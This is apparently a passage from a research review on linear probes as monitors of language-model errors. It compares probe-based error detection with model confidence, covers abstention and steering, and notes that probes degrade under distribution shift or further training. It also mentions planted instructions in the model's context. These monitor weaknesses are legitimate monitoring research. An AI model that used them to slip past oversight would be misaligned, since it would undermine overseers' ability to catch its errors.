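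This is less surprising when the planted instruction comes after the description. Information only travels from earlier tokens to later ones, so the instruction cannot affect a probe at the description's tokens. That makes the probe useful for monitoring, but its output is no evidence that the model "believes" the description while it answers. Faithful statements from the probe are more informative if the planted instruction comes first or if the model's training caused the wrong answers.

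The method also assumes that each token holds at most one value per domain. If Bob's tokens hold Alice's country as well as his own, the probe can return only one of them. If it returns Alice's, the algorithm might assign her country to Bob. Nearly separate slots would make this mistake less likely, because a probe for the current entity's directions would hardly respond to the copy of Alice's country. Feng and colleagues did not study such copies.

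### Probes as monitors

Even without correcting an answer, a monitor can be useful by flagging the case for a person to check, making the system decline to answer, or triggering a search for more information. Basu and colleagues suggest flagging cases for triage, but they didn't test it.

A monitor does not always need information that the model uses. To check an answer against a text, the probe only has to read the text's content correctly. But a claim about why the model gave an answer, or what it will do next, needs evidence from interventions.

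A probe's confidence alone may be a poor indicator of the model's errors, because the probe can be confident and right while the model is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore used a score that equals the probe's confidence if the probe and the model agree, and minus that confidence if they don't. This score detected errors better than the gap between the model's top two logits, improving AUROC by 0.079 (interval 0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence alone improved it by only 0.003.

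Simpler methods are competitive, though. The disagreement score beat the entropy of the model's output (how widely it spreads its probabilities) by only 0.025, and the interval includes zero. In the trivia study, the model's own confidence detected errors better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest difference in the results table is 0.101, although the paper's text gives 0.157. In Liu's study, a separate probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions. The best of five uncertainty measures from a single answer reached 0.569, but asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.635.

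Probes can give a warning before the model writes anything, whereas confidence in an answer is available only once there is an answer. In the trivia study, however, this early signal was weak, with the probes reaching an AUROC of at most 0.66 just before the answer.

Getting a model to decline to answer seems easier than getting it to correct its answer. When Liu's system withheld the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Taking the majority of ten sampled answers reached 72.7% without withholding any, but used ten times the compute. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The share of refusals rose by 18 to 44 points among errors that the models rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points among errors they repeated consistently. Steering therefore misses the errors that sampling several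 answers would also miss. It also rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even on questions the model sometimes answered correctly.

Monitors also have to work on texts and models that differ from those they were trained on. In six models, the disagreement score still outperformed the model's confidence when the vocabulary, or the wording or amount of distractor text, changed. When two of these changed together, it fell below the model's confidence in one of the six. Further training of the model can also make a probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through training on code and found that the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the loss came from using an outdated probe.
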